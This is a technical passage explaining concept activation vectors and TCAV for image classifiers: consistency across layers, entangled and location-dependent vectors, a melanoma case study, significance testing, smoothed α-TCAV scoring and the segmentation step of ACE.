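Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined how a CAV's meaning depends on the layer, on other concepts and on location. They needed a network whose use of each concept they knew, so they built Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image contains four shapes, whose colour, brightness, size, texture and position the program sets. The standard version has six colours, five kinds of shape and three textures. Every combination of two or three of these concepts is a class, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to many classes. To get nearly all the classes right, a network has to represent every concept and use it correctly. The small convolutional network they trained was right 99.98% of the time on unseen images.

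To compare two layers, let $g$ be the part of the network between them. A CAV $u$ in the earlier layer and a CAV $v$ in the later one are consistent if, for the activation $a$ of every image at the earlier layer,

$$g(a + u) = g(a) + v$$

In other words, a step along $u$ has to end up in the same place as a step along $v$ taken later. Rearranging gives $v = g(a+u) - g(a)$. The left side is the same for every $a$, so differentiating with respect to $a$ gives

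$$g'(a + u) = g'(a)$$

The slopes of $g$ must therefore repeat after every step of $u$. Nicolson and colleagues show that this is possible only if $g$ is a linear function plus one that repeats with period $u$. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A step of $-1$ before a ReLU lowers the output by 1 if the activation starts at 3, by 0.4 if it starts at 0.4, and not at all if it starts at $-2$, so no single step after the ReLU matches all three changes.

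Almost any two vectors would fail such a strict test, so the size of the failure matters more. Nicolson and colleagues took a small step along the "striped" vector in one layer of a ResNet-50, passed the result on to a later layer, and measured its distance from the point reached by stepping along that layer's own "striped" vector. The distance was smaller than for random vectors but larger than for a vector optimised to minimise it, and even the optimised vector did not bring it to zero. Nicolson and colleagues speculate that the layers represent different components of a concept. Pictures generated from their "car" vectors support this, showing box-like objects in the earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars only in the later ones.

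Testing the same concept at a different layer can reverse the conclusion. A concept counts as positive for a class if its TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs, usually about 0.5, and negative if it is below. In Elements, "cross" was positive for "solid red squares" at one layer and negative at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to be positive for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no apparent effect at earlier ones, although accuracy was above 96% throughout.

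To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers, $L_+$ out of $L$, at which a concept's score lies above the random average:

$$S = \left|\,2\left(\frac{L_+}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

With eight layers, $S$ is 1 if all agree, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly. The mean $S$ was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 concept-class pairs in the ResNet-50. Most pairs were fairly consistent, but $S$ was 0.5 or less for 23% of pairs in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50.

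Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between layers that give different results. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how a "dog" vector affects predictions for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The right answer is known here because 117 of the classes are dog breeds. A step along the vector raised the prediction for a dog breed about 70% of the time, and for most other classes about half the time. At several late layers, however, the vector affected dog breeds no differently from other classes. The researchers attribute this to the vector itself, not to difficulty in separating dogs from other things at those layers.

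Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers and trusting a result more if it is consistent across them. *GCAV* (2025) describes similar fluctuations in GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional network, including one layer at which every concept tested scored high for "zebra". It proposes a single vector for all layers, which makes the scores much steadier. But if the layers do represent different components of a concept, steadier scores could hide real differences between layers.

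### Vectors that respond to a second concept

A CAV trained on "red" may also respond to triangles. Nicolson and colleagues define the "red" vector as entangled with "triangle" if every image with triangles lies further along it than every image without them:

$$v_{\text{red}} \cdot a_{\text{triangle}} > v_{\text{red}} \cdot a_{\text{no triangle}}$$

They produced this effect deliberately by training networks on three versions of Elements, each with only three colours. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles also came in blue and green. In the third, every red shape was a triangle and every triangle was red. The "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the network trained on the first version and a small positive association in the second network. In the third,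 they were almost as similar to each other as vectors computed repeatedly for the same concept.

The scores changed too. The class "striped triangles" is defined only by texture and shape, and in the balanced version only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This doesn't rule it out, because a red shape in this version is always a triangle, so redness is evidence for the class. Red could slightly raise the logit for the class without causing the network to misclassify any blue triangles. TCAV counts only the direction of an effect, so even a tiny contribution could produce a high score. We therefore can't tell from a high score for "red" whether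 the network uses the colour or the vector has picked up the shape.

Concepts that exclude each other often had vectors with negative cosine similarity, so that "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues see this as a feature of how the network represents colours, but the comparison images could have the same effect. Suppose that the mean activations for $k$ colours are all equally far apart, and that the comparison images contain every colour equally often. Difference-of-means vectors for the colours then all start from the common centre, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of

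$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is $-0.5$ for three colours and $-0.2$ for six. Nicolson and colleagues did find weaker negative similarities in the version with six colours.

One suggested check for real photographs is to compute the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and see whether they make sense. In the ResNet-50, the vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the example pictures show a hedge beside a path or road, which would explain the otherwise odd match with "hedge". The check covers only concepts for which the analyst has computed a vector, so it would have missed the link to hedges if nobody had included them.

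### Vectors that encode a location

A CAV from a flattened layer can encode a concept's location in the image as well as the concept itself. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if every image with the concept in one location lies further along it than every image with the concept in another location. They created such vectors from Elements images with stripes only on the left or only on the right, and from ImageNet photographs with either the middle or the edges greyed out.

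To see which positions a CAV draws on, they fold it back into the layer's block of height, width and channels, and compute the length of the piece at each position:

$$S_{h,w} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{h,w,c}^2}$$

A CAV's spatial norm at a position is the length of the vector formed by its channel values there. Suppose a layer has two positions with two channels each, and the CAV is $(0.7, -0.7)$ on the left and $(0.1, 0.1)$ on the right. The spatial norms are 0.99 and 0.14, so the conceptual sensitivity comes mostly from the left unless the gradient is much larger on the right. Averaging the channel values at each position would instead give 0 and 0.1, which would suggest that the right contributes more.

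When the example images had stripes on one side only, the spatial norms were high on that side and close to zero on the other. When the stripes could be anywhere, the norms were even when averaged over many vectors, but each individual "striped" vector in the ResNet had its own uneven pattern, which changed with the comparison images. A single CAV therefore weights some locations more heavily than others for arbitrary reasons.

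Averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the vectors share. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found one with maps that divide the linear classifier's output among the positions of an image:

$$\phi_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{h,w,c}\, a_{h,w,c}$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the layer's height and width, and the values of $\phi$ add up to the classifier's output $v \cdot a + b$. For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the corner indicates whether the photograph shows the outdoors, perhaps through the sky, though they find it odd that the rest of the sky isn't highlighted too. None of their other visual checks revealed the corner highlighting. It was much less common in vectors from pooled activations, which have the same weight at every position, so they recommend pooling.

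Nicolson and colleagues argue that the properties they describe are a reason to check CAVs, not to give them up, and they show that spatial dependence can be useful. A network is translation invariant for a concept if its response is the same wherever the concept appears. An analyst can test this by comparing the TCAV scores of vectors for different locations, though pooling would make this test impossible. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, "stripes on the left" scored high, while "stripes on the right" often didn't differ from random CAVs, so the network was not translation invariant for stripes. They also found ImageNet classes for which the middle and edge versions of one concept had opposite effects.

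### The checks applied to a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a medical case, modelled on an earlier skin-cancer study that had used CAVs at only one layer. They adapted a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, and it reached an AUC of 0.91. The concept images were photographs of skin lesions in which experts had labelled clinical features, such as streaks and blood vessels, as regular, irregular or absent. They also added dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture, three concepts that a good classifier should ignore. Each concept had 70 images and 30 different sets of comparison images.

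With random comparison images, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore used comparison images without the feature, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. But the new vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which one would expect to point in opposing directions, had a similarity of 0.11, while "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of zero or less with every remaining concept. This pattern did not appear with random comparison images.

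Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison images caused it, and a simple example shows how they could. Suppose that the mean activations for regular, irregular and absent vessels form a triangle with equal sides. If the comparison images all lack vessels, the vectors run from the "absent" corner to the other two corners. They are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If the comparison images are instead an equal mixture of all three kinds, the vectors start from the centre of the triangle and their similarity is $-0.5$, even though the concept images and the network are the same. A vector that starts from "absent" partly represents the presence of vessels rather than their regularity. A relative CAV between regular and irregular vessels would leave that part out.

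The TCAV scores alone would not have revealed the problem. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as experts would expect. Many scores were consistent across layers, and they were similar with either kind of comparison image. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful scores, because one set is too inaccurate and the other doesn't represent the intended concepts.

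The vectors for the three irrelevant concepts were more accurate, at 80% to 90%. In the earlier layers, the spatial norms for "dark corners" were high in the corners, as expected. Those for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top, so Nicolson and colleagues retrained the vectors for all three concepts on randomly flipped images. Accuracy improved and more layers gave significant scores, though the norms for "dark borders" hardly changed. The results weakly suggest that the network is sensitive to dark corners. For "ruler", one layer indicated a positive influence on the melanoma prediction and a later layer indicated a negative one. The accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no basis for preferring either result.

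## Scoring how a class responds to a concept

Once the CAV for "striped" has passed the first-stage checks, TCAV's second stage reduces the conceptual sensitivities of all the zebra photographs to a single score. Much of the later work on TCAV is about what information this step loses and how much the score depends on chance.

### From one photograph to a whole class

Let $x$ be a photograph of class $k$, and let $v$ be a CAV of length 1 for concept $C$ at layer $l$. A step of size $\epsilon$ along $v$ moves the activation from $f_l(x)$ to $f_l(x) + \epsilon v$. Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity as the change in the logit per unit of step, for ever smaller steps:

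$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The right-hand side is the sum of slopes times steps from the earlier example of a layer with two numbers, but with one term for every activation. The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so a program can compute it once per photograph and reuse it for every CAV at that layer.

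The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of photographs } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of photographs in } X_k}$$

A score near 1 means that a small step towards the concept raises the logit for nearly every photograph of the class, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A score around 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

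The two-dimensional CAV from the first stage points along $(2, -1)$ and has the unit vector $(0.894, -0.447)$. Suppose the class has five photographs with the gradients in the table below. The sensitivity for the first photograph is $0.5 \times 0.894 - 0.2 \times 0.447 = 0.358$. The last column gives the sensitivities for a vector along $(1.4, -1)$, about 9 degrees from the CAV.

| Gradient | Sensitivity along $(2, -1)$ | Sensitivity along $(1.4, -1)$ |
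|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0.2)$ | 0.358 | 0.291 |
| $(0.1, 0.4)$ | −0.089 | −0.151 |
| $(0.3, 0.1)$ | 0.224 | 0.186 |
| $(0.2, 0.3)$ | 0.045 | −0.012 |
| $(-0.2, 0.1)$ | −0.224 | −0.221 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.6** | **0.4** |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive for the first vector and two for the second, so the score drops from 0.6 to 0.4. An analyst would conclude from the first score that the concept mostly raises the logit, and from the second that it mostly lowers it. Only the fourth photograph's sensitivity changed sign, and it was close to zero both times. The average sensitivity fell from 0.063 to 0.019 but stayed positive. One flip matters less in a real class, which has many more photographs, but real vectors for the same concept can also differ by much more than 9 degrees.

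Counting signs discards the size of each effect. The first photograph's 0.358 and the fourth's 0.045 contribute equally to the score of 0.6. A concept that raises the logit at a rate of 0.01 in every photograph scores 1, so it ranks above one that raises it at a rate of 5 in nine photographs out of ten, which scores 0.9. Schnoor and colleagues add that a sensitivity of zero counts the same as a negative one, so a class that ignored a concept completely would score 0, as if the concept counted against it.

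Kim and colleagues use only the sign of each slope, but mention that one could use the magnitude instead. They chose the fraction of positive slopes because it is easy to interpret for a whole class. Using signs also avoids a problem with magnitudes, which are hard to compare across layers because they depend on the scale of each layer's activations. Multiplying all the activations by ten leaves every sign unchanged.

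### Layers where every photograph has the same sign

In many convolutional networks, the last block of activations goes through only two more steps. The network averages each channel over all positions in the image and then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. If there are $P$ positions, and $a_{p,c}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$, the logit of class $k$ is

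$$b_k + \sum_c w_{k,c} \left( \frac{1}{P} \sum_p a_{p,c} \right)$$

Raising $a_{p,c}$ by a small amount changes the logit by $w_{k,c}/P$ times that amount, whatever the photograph shows. Every photograph thus has the same gradient, and the sensitivity is

$$S = \frac{1}{P} \sum_c w_{k,c} \sum_p v_{p,c}$$

The right-hand side depends on the output weights and the CAV but not on the photograph, so every photograph has the same sensitivity. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if that sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any layer from which the logit is a linear function plus a constant.

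For example, suppose the gradient is $(0.4, 0.7)$ for every photograph. The sensitivity is 0.045 along $(2, -1)$ and $-0.081$ along $(1.4, -1)$, so the same turn of 9 degrees now changes the score from 1 to 0. A score of 1 at such a layer means only that the angle between the CAV and the class's output weights is less than 90 degrees, so the angle could be 10 degrees or 89.

Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV on the last layers of their skin-cancer classifiers, the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and every run gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. When they used the default settings of the TCAV program in Captum, a software library for explaining networks, 95.8% of the scores were 0 or 1.

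Averaging over several CAVs can hide the problem. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and tested the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond". At the last convolutional block of Inception-V3, 30 SVM vectors gave an average score of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and fourteen of 0 produce exactly these figures. A step along each vector raised the logit in either all the photographs or none, so the average does not mean that a step towards "necktie" raises it in about half of them.

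### Using the penultimate layer as a shortcut

E-TCAV, by Aslam and colleagues, uses this property to save time. The penultimate layer is the list of channel averages that feeds the linear output. A CAV $v$ at this layer has a TCAV score of 1 if $w_k \cdot v$ is positive and 0 if it isn't. The weights $w_k$ are already stored in the network, so the calculation needs no photographs of the class and no gradients. E-TCAV uses this result to estimate the score at any of the last five or so layers. By default, it computes the CAV as a difference of means, which gives the same vector as PatternCAV.

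The estimate is useful only if those layers would give similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure the agreement between an earlier layer and the penultimate one as

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |T_i - T'_i|$$

where $n$ is the number of concepts, and $T_i$ and $T'_i$ are the TCAV scores of concept $i$ at the two layers. For a single concept, the agreement is the fraction of thresholds between 0 and 1 for which both scores fall on the same side. They treat an agreement above 0.75 as high. For comparison, if the penultimate score were a coin flip between 0 and 1, the agreement would average 0.5 whatever the other layer's score was.

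They measured agreement for five layers in each of three networks, Inception-V3, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on four image datasets. With differences of means, agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of the 60 cases. High agreement was guaranteed in some of these cases. In Inception-V3 and ResNet50, only the averaging step separates the last of the five layers from the penultimate one, and averaging a difference of means over positions gives the difference of the averaged means, so the two scores must be equal when computed from the same images. The measured agreement there was between 0.955 and 1.

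The earlier layers are a better test, and their results are mixed. On ImageNet, where the researchers tested "stripes" for animals such as zebras and tigers, agreement in ResNet50 fell from 1.000 at the last layer to 0.662, 0.631, 0.352 and 0.244 at the ones before it. An agreement of 0.244 means that the two scores differed by 0.756 on average, so the shortcut would usually give the wrong answer. SVM vectors did better, falling from 0.950 to 0.443, and Aslam and colleagues recommend them for ImageNet. They suspect that the difference of means gives a worse concept vector on such a complex task. But the SVM's scores are less stable. Their standard deviation for ResNet50 on ImageNet averaged 0.134, compared with 0.047 for the difference of means.

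The shortcut saved only 13% to 32% of the running time, depending on the network and layer, because the analyst still has to compute the CAV. It gives no information about how photographs within the class differ. It also can't reveal conflicting results between layers, which were one of the warning signs in the first stage.

### Testing a score against chance

Any set of images produces a CAV, including a folder of random photographs, and that CAV will have a TCAV score for every class. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with fresh random comparison images, typically 500 times, and compute a score each time. They argue that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores across these runs. To test this, they use a two-sided t-test of whether the average score differs from 0.5. For $s$ runs with average score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $d$, the test statistic is

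$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{s}}$$

The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true average were 0.5. With 30 runs, an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.15, $t$ is 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.04. With 500 runs and the same average and standard deviation, $t$ is 8.9. Even an average of 0.52 would then give a p-value of about 0.003. So a concept can be highly significant even if it raises the logit only slightly more often than it lowers it.

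The more tests an analyst runs, the more likely at least one will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two, which would lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.025. This is a small correction for someone who tests 20 concepts at 10 layers. If none of the concepts had any effect, 200 valid tests at 0.025 would still give about five significant results.

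Other researchers compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are made from random photographs instead of concept images. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, required a concept's average score to differ significantly from that of random CAVs. If both groups of random photographs are the same size and come from the same collection, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. High and low scores are then equally likely, so the average is 0.5. But sensitivities of exactly zero never count as positive, so they pull the average for random CAVs below 0.5. Measuring the scores of random CAVs, rather than assuming an average of 0.5, accounts for this and shows how widely the scores of meaningless vectors vary.

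Neither test fully accounts for the fact that all the runs for a concept share the same concept images. Suppose an analyst puts 50 random photographs in a folder, calls them a concept, and compares them with 30 fresh sets of 50 random photographs. Suppose also that every photograph of the class has the same gradient at the chosen layer, and that the CAV is the difference of means. A run then scores 1 if the folder's mean activation has a larger dot product with this gradient than the comparison set's mean activation does, and 0 otherwise. The number of runs that score 1 is therefore the folder's rank, counting from 0, among 31 sets of random photographs. Since all 31 sets were chosen in the same way, every number from 0 to 30 is equally likely.

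The t-test gives a p-value below 0.05 if nine or fewer of the runs score 1, or if 21 or more do. These are 20 of the 31 possible results, so a meaningless folder passes the test about 65% of the time. With 500 runs, it passes about 91% of the time, because more runs measure the folder's accidental direction more precisely. Comparing the 30 scores with those of 30 random CAVs in an ordinary two-sample t-test helps somewhat, but roughly half of meaningless folders would still pass.

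This is an extreme case, since photographs at earlier layers have different gradients and don't all change sign together, but the reason applies generally. A small p-value shows that this folder differs from random photographs in a way that consistently affects the class's logit. It doesn't show that another folder of striped pictures would give the same result, or that stripes are the difference that matters. For a stricter comparison, one could make many random folders, give each its own full set of runs, and check whether the concept's average falls outside the range of their averages. Collecting a second folder for the same concept would also help.

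### Reading the 2018 results

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception-V3, two networks trained on ImageNet. The concepts included colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were among the classes the networks had learned. All the results they present passed their significance test.

Some results matched common sense. "Red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. These scores come from relative CAVs, so the zebra result means that moving from the other textures towards stripes raises the zebra logit in a large share of zebra photographs. The scores don't measure the size of the increase. "Arms" scored higher for dumbbells than the other concepts tested, which means that moving towards "arms" raises the dumbbell logit in more of the dumbbell photographs, though the increase in each one could still be smaller.

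Other results pointed to biases. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which agreed with earlier findings from a different method. Kim and colleagues conclude that the networks were sensitive to gender and race, though nobody had trained them to recognise either. The apron score supports the claim that a step along the "female" vector tends to raise the apron logit. But the vector may not represent gender alone, since clothing or setting may also have differed between the example images used in the first stage.

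The scores also varied with layer depth. The race concept affected "ping-pong ball" more strongly close to the output, while textures such as "striped" affected "zebra" in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues regard scores near the output as evidence of a more direct influence on the prediction.

At a layer in the middle of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but its CAVs failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras. The test therefore removed an implausible result, which is some evidence that it works. However, Kim and colleagues could recognise the "dotted" score as spurious because they knew what zebras look like. An analyst who tests an unfamiliar medical concept has no such knowledge, and a folder of concept images that share an irrelevant feature could pass the test.

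### Why more images do not settle a neutral concept

As the number of random images $N$ grows, the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of each photograph's conceptual sensitivity falls at the same rate. In their experiments with a ResNet-50 and concepts such as "striped" and "dotted", however, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first but then often levelled off.

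They attribute this to borderline photographs, whose sensitivities are so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can reverse their sign. All the photographs share one CAV, so many of these sensitivities can change sign together, whereas independent changes would mostly cancel out in a large class.

Schnoor and colleagues analyse the case of a single photograph. They assume that its measured sensitivity $S_N$ varies around a true value $\mu$ according to a normal distribution:

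$$S_N \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu, \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

Here $N$ counts the concept images as well as the random ones, and $\sigma$ measures how strongly the choice of images affects the result. TCAV turns $S_N$ into a vote, which is 1 if $S_N$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The probability $p$ of a positive vote and the variance of the vote are

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{variance} = p(1 - p)$$

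where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For a weakly positive concept with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$, the probability of a positive vote is 0.69 with 25 images, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400, so the vote becomes reliable. For a neutral concept, $\mu$ is zero and the probability is 0.5 for every $N$. The measured sensitivity gets ever closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin flip. The variance of the vote stays at 0.25, the highest possible value for a number between 0 and 1.

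Few concepts will have a true effect of exactly zero, but a very small effect causes nearly the same difficulty. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.01, reaching a probability of 0.98 takes 40,000 images. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the score is therefore least stable for borderline concepts, where an analyst most needs a reliable answer.

### Replacing the sign with a smooth curve

α-TCAV replaces the all-or-nothing vote with $\Phi(\alpha S_N)$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the sensitivity goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. A sensitivity of zero gives 0.5. As $\alpha$ grows, the rise steepens and the curve approaches the original vote. As $\alpha$ shrinks toward 0, every score approaches 0.5.

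For a class, they first divide each photograph's sensitivity $S_i$ by its standard deviation $\tau_i$, which measures how much the sensitivity would vary if the analyst drew new images and recomputed the CAV. They then average over the $m$ photographs:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right), \qquad \tau_i^2 = g_i^\top \Sigma_v\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the photograph's gradient and $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance of the CAV, or how its entries vary together from one draw of images to the next. When the CAV is a difference of means, $\Sigma_v$ is the covariance of the concept activations divided by the number of concept images, plus the same quantity for the random images. A small concept folder therefore moves the score towards 0.5, whereas the 2018 t-test does not take the folder's size into account.

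The number $\kappa$ sets the steepness, and Schnoor and colleagues recommend two values. With $\kappa = 1$, each photograph's term is the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, given the measured sensitivity and assuming all true values were equally plausible beforehand. If $\tau_i$ is 0.1 for all five photographs in the earlier table, the first vector scores 0.57 instead of 0.6. Turning the vector by 9 degrees lowers the score to 0.50 instead of 0.4, because the fourth photograph's term drops from 0.67 to 0.45 instead of from 1 to 0.

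The other value reproduces the average result of an older remedy, which Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. It splits the available images into $s$ equal batches, computes a CAV and a score from each, and averages the scores. Each batch has only a fraction $1/s$ of the images, so the standard deviation of the sensitivity is $\sqrt{s}$ times larger. For a photograph with true sensitivity $\mu_i$, the expected results of the two methods are

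$$\text{Multi-TCAV: } \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\sqrt{s}\,\tau_i}\right), \qquad \text{α-TCAV: } \Phi\left(\frac{\kappa \mu_i}{\tau_i \sqrt{1 + \kappa^2}}\right)$$

They are equal when $\kappa / \sqrt{1 + \kappa^2} = 1/\sqrt{s}$, which gives $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s - 1}$. With five batches, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging over several runs of modest size, because the variance of the average falls as $1/s$, but Schnoor and colleagues recommend using all the images for one CAV and then applying the smooth curve. The table uses their formulas to compare the two remedies for one photograph. It assumes 400 images, four batches of 100 for Multi-TCAV, and either a neutral concept or the weakly positive one with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$.

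| Method | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Weakly positive: mean | Weakly positive: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign only | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| Multi-TCAV, four CAVs | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{3}$ | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.84 | 0.017 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.92 | 0.017 |

Splitting the images helps a lot when the concept is neutral. When the concept is weakly positive, Multi-TCAV does worse than a single CAV because its mean is closer to 0.5 and its variance is higher. The matched version of α-TCAV has the same mean as Multi-TCAV and a lower variance in both cases. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher, for both whole classes and single photographs, if the CAV is normally distributed and its covariance is known. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the covariance, and the guarantee may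 then fail. Multi-TCAV doesn't need this estimate.

The two groups' procedures also differ somewhat. Wenkmann and Garreau use all the concept images in every run and divide up only the random ones, which are easy to collect, while Schnoor and colleagues divide up both. Splitting a folder of 30 concept images into five batches would leave only six per CAV, so Schnoor and colleagues' version of averaging is at a greater disadvantage when concept images are scarce.

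With $\kappa = 1$, α-TCAV also doesn't make a neutral concept's score settle as the number of images grows, because the measured sensitivity and the standard deviation that divides it both shrink. The result for one photograph is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.083 for every $N$. The score settles at 0.5 if the analyst keeps $\alpha$ fixed while adding images, or uses the matched version and raises $s$ along with the number of images. Neither value of $\kappa$ makes the score measure how strongly a concept affects the logit, because with enough images even a tiny positive effect gives a score close to 1.

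### Results on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on CUB-200-2011, a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They kept the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and trained a nonlinear classifier on top of them, because with a linear one the concept sensitivity would have had the same sign for every photograph of a class. They examined ten attributes and ten species with 40, 160 or 400 images per CAV, and used five batches for Multi-TCAV. They drew the images 250 times for each setting and repeated everything with three differently initialised networks.

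Using more images reduced the variance of the class scores for every method, including standard TCAV, though generally more slowly than $1/N$. Standard TCAV's scores varied the most throughout, and those of the matched version of α-TCAV varied the least while staying close to Multi-TCAV in accuracy. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The matched version ranked them almost exactly as Multi-TCAV did, and the version with $\kappa = 1$ ranked them almost exactly as standard TCAV did. An analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts scores highest would therefore gain little from the smooth curve.

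The scores for single photographs were checked against two references for the correct sign. The first used the difference between the average of all the reference photographs with the attribute and the average of all those without it. This difference partly reflects which species tend to have the attribute, so the second was calculated by comparing photographs within each species and then averaging over the species. The version with $\kappa = 1$ performed best against the first reference, but the more cautious matched version was generally better against the second. Both comparisons left out photographs for which the reference was uncertain, including many of the borderline cases that motivated the method.

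For some of the smoothed methods, the error in the class score relative to the second reference even rose slightly as the number of images grew. Schnoor and colleagues explain that more images bring the CAV closer to a direction that still mixes the attribute with the species. Smoothing can't remove this mismatch, which accounts for more of the error once the random variation is small.

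## Extracting concepts from a class's own images with ACE

ACE replaces TCAV's hand-collected examples with groups of similar segments from the class's own images. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019), an earlier version of the ACE paper, calls the method DTCAV and explains a few steps that the final version mentions only briefly.

The settings below are from 2019, when Ghorbani and colleagues explained Inception-V3 by running the whole procedure separately for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes.

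### Cutting the photographs into segments

"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" used 50 random photographs of each class from the training set as discovery images. It used so few on the reasoning that the concepts that matter for a class tend to appear in many of its photographs.

They cut each photograph into segments with SLIC, a standard algorithm that they chose over several others for its speed and the quality of its segments. To produce $k$ segments, SLIC places $k$ centres on an even grid with a spacing of $S$ pixels. It assigns each pixel to the nearest centre in its neighbourhood, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats these two steps several times. The distance from a pixel to a centre combines colour and position:

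$$D = \sqrt{d_{\text{colour}}^2 + m^2 \left(\frac{d_{\text{position}}}{S}\right)^2}$$

A large $m$ gives compact, regular patches, and a small $m$ gives patches that follow the colour boundaries in the picture.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran SLIC three times on every photograph, to produce 15, 50 and 80 segments, because concepts differ in size. With 15 segments, the average segment in Inception-V3's 299 by 299 pixel input has the area of a square 77 pixels wide (6.7% of the picture), which is enough for a small object or a large part of one. With 80 segments, the average has the area of a square 33 pixels wide (1.25%), which may hold only a texture or a colour.

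SLIC uses only colour and position, so it can't detect where an object ends. In a close-up of a zebra, a small segment may cover a single black stripe and produce a plain black patch. Running SLIC at three segment sizes gives some protection against this, because a larger segment would contain several stripes. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues still worried that segmentation could extract meaningless segments, which would make the resulting concepts useless for debugging a model.

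The three runs give 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 per class. The actual number is somewhat lower because the same region can come out almost unchanged at two sizes. In the earlier version, Ghorbani and colleagues removed such duplicates by their Jaccard similarity, which is the area two segments share divided by the area they cover together. Two segments of 1,500 and 1,400 pixels with 1,300 pixels in common have a similarity of 1,300/1,600, or 0.81. A square 33 pixels wide inside one 77 pixels wide has a similarity of only about 0.18, so the program can keep both.

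### From a segment to an activation

The network accepts only full-sized pictures, but segments are small and irregular. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore resized each segment to the input size, then filled the empty part of the picture with grey. The main text of the ACE paper describes the resizing and the appendix describes the grey padding, while the paper's earlier version includes both.

The amount of grey depends heavily on whether the program enlarges the segment. An oval segment fills about 79% of the smallest rectangle around it, so enlarging that rectangle to the full input leaves about 21% grey. Pasting an average segment from the finest level onto a grey canvas at its original size would have left almost 99% grey.

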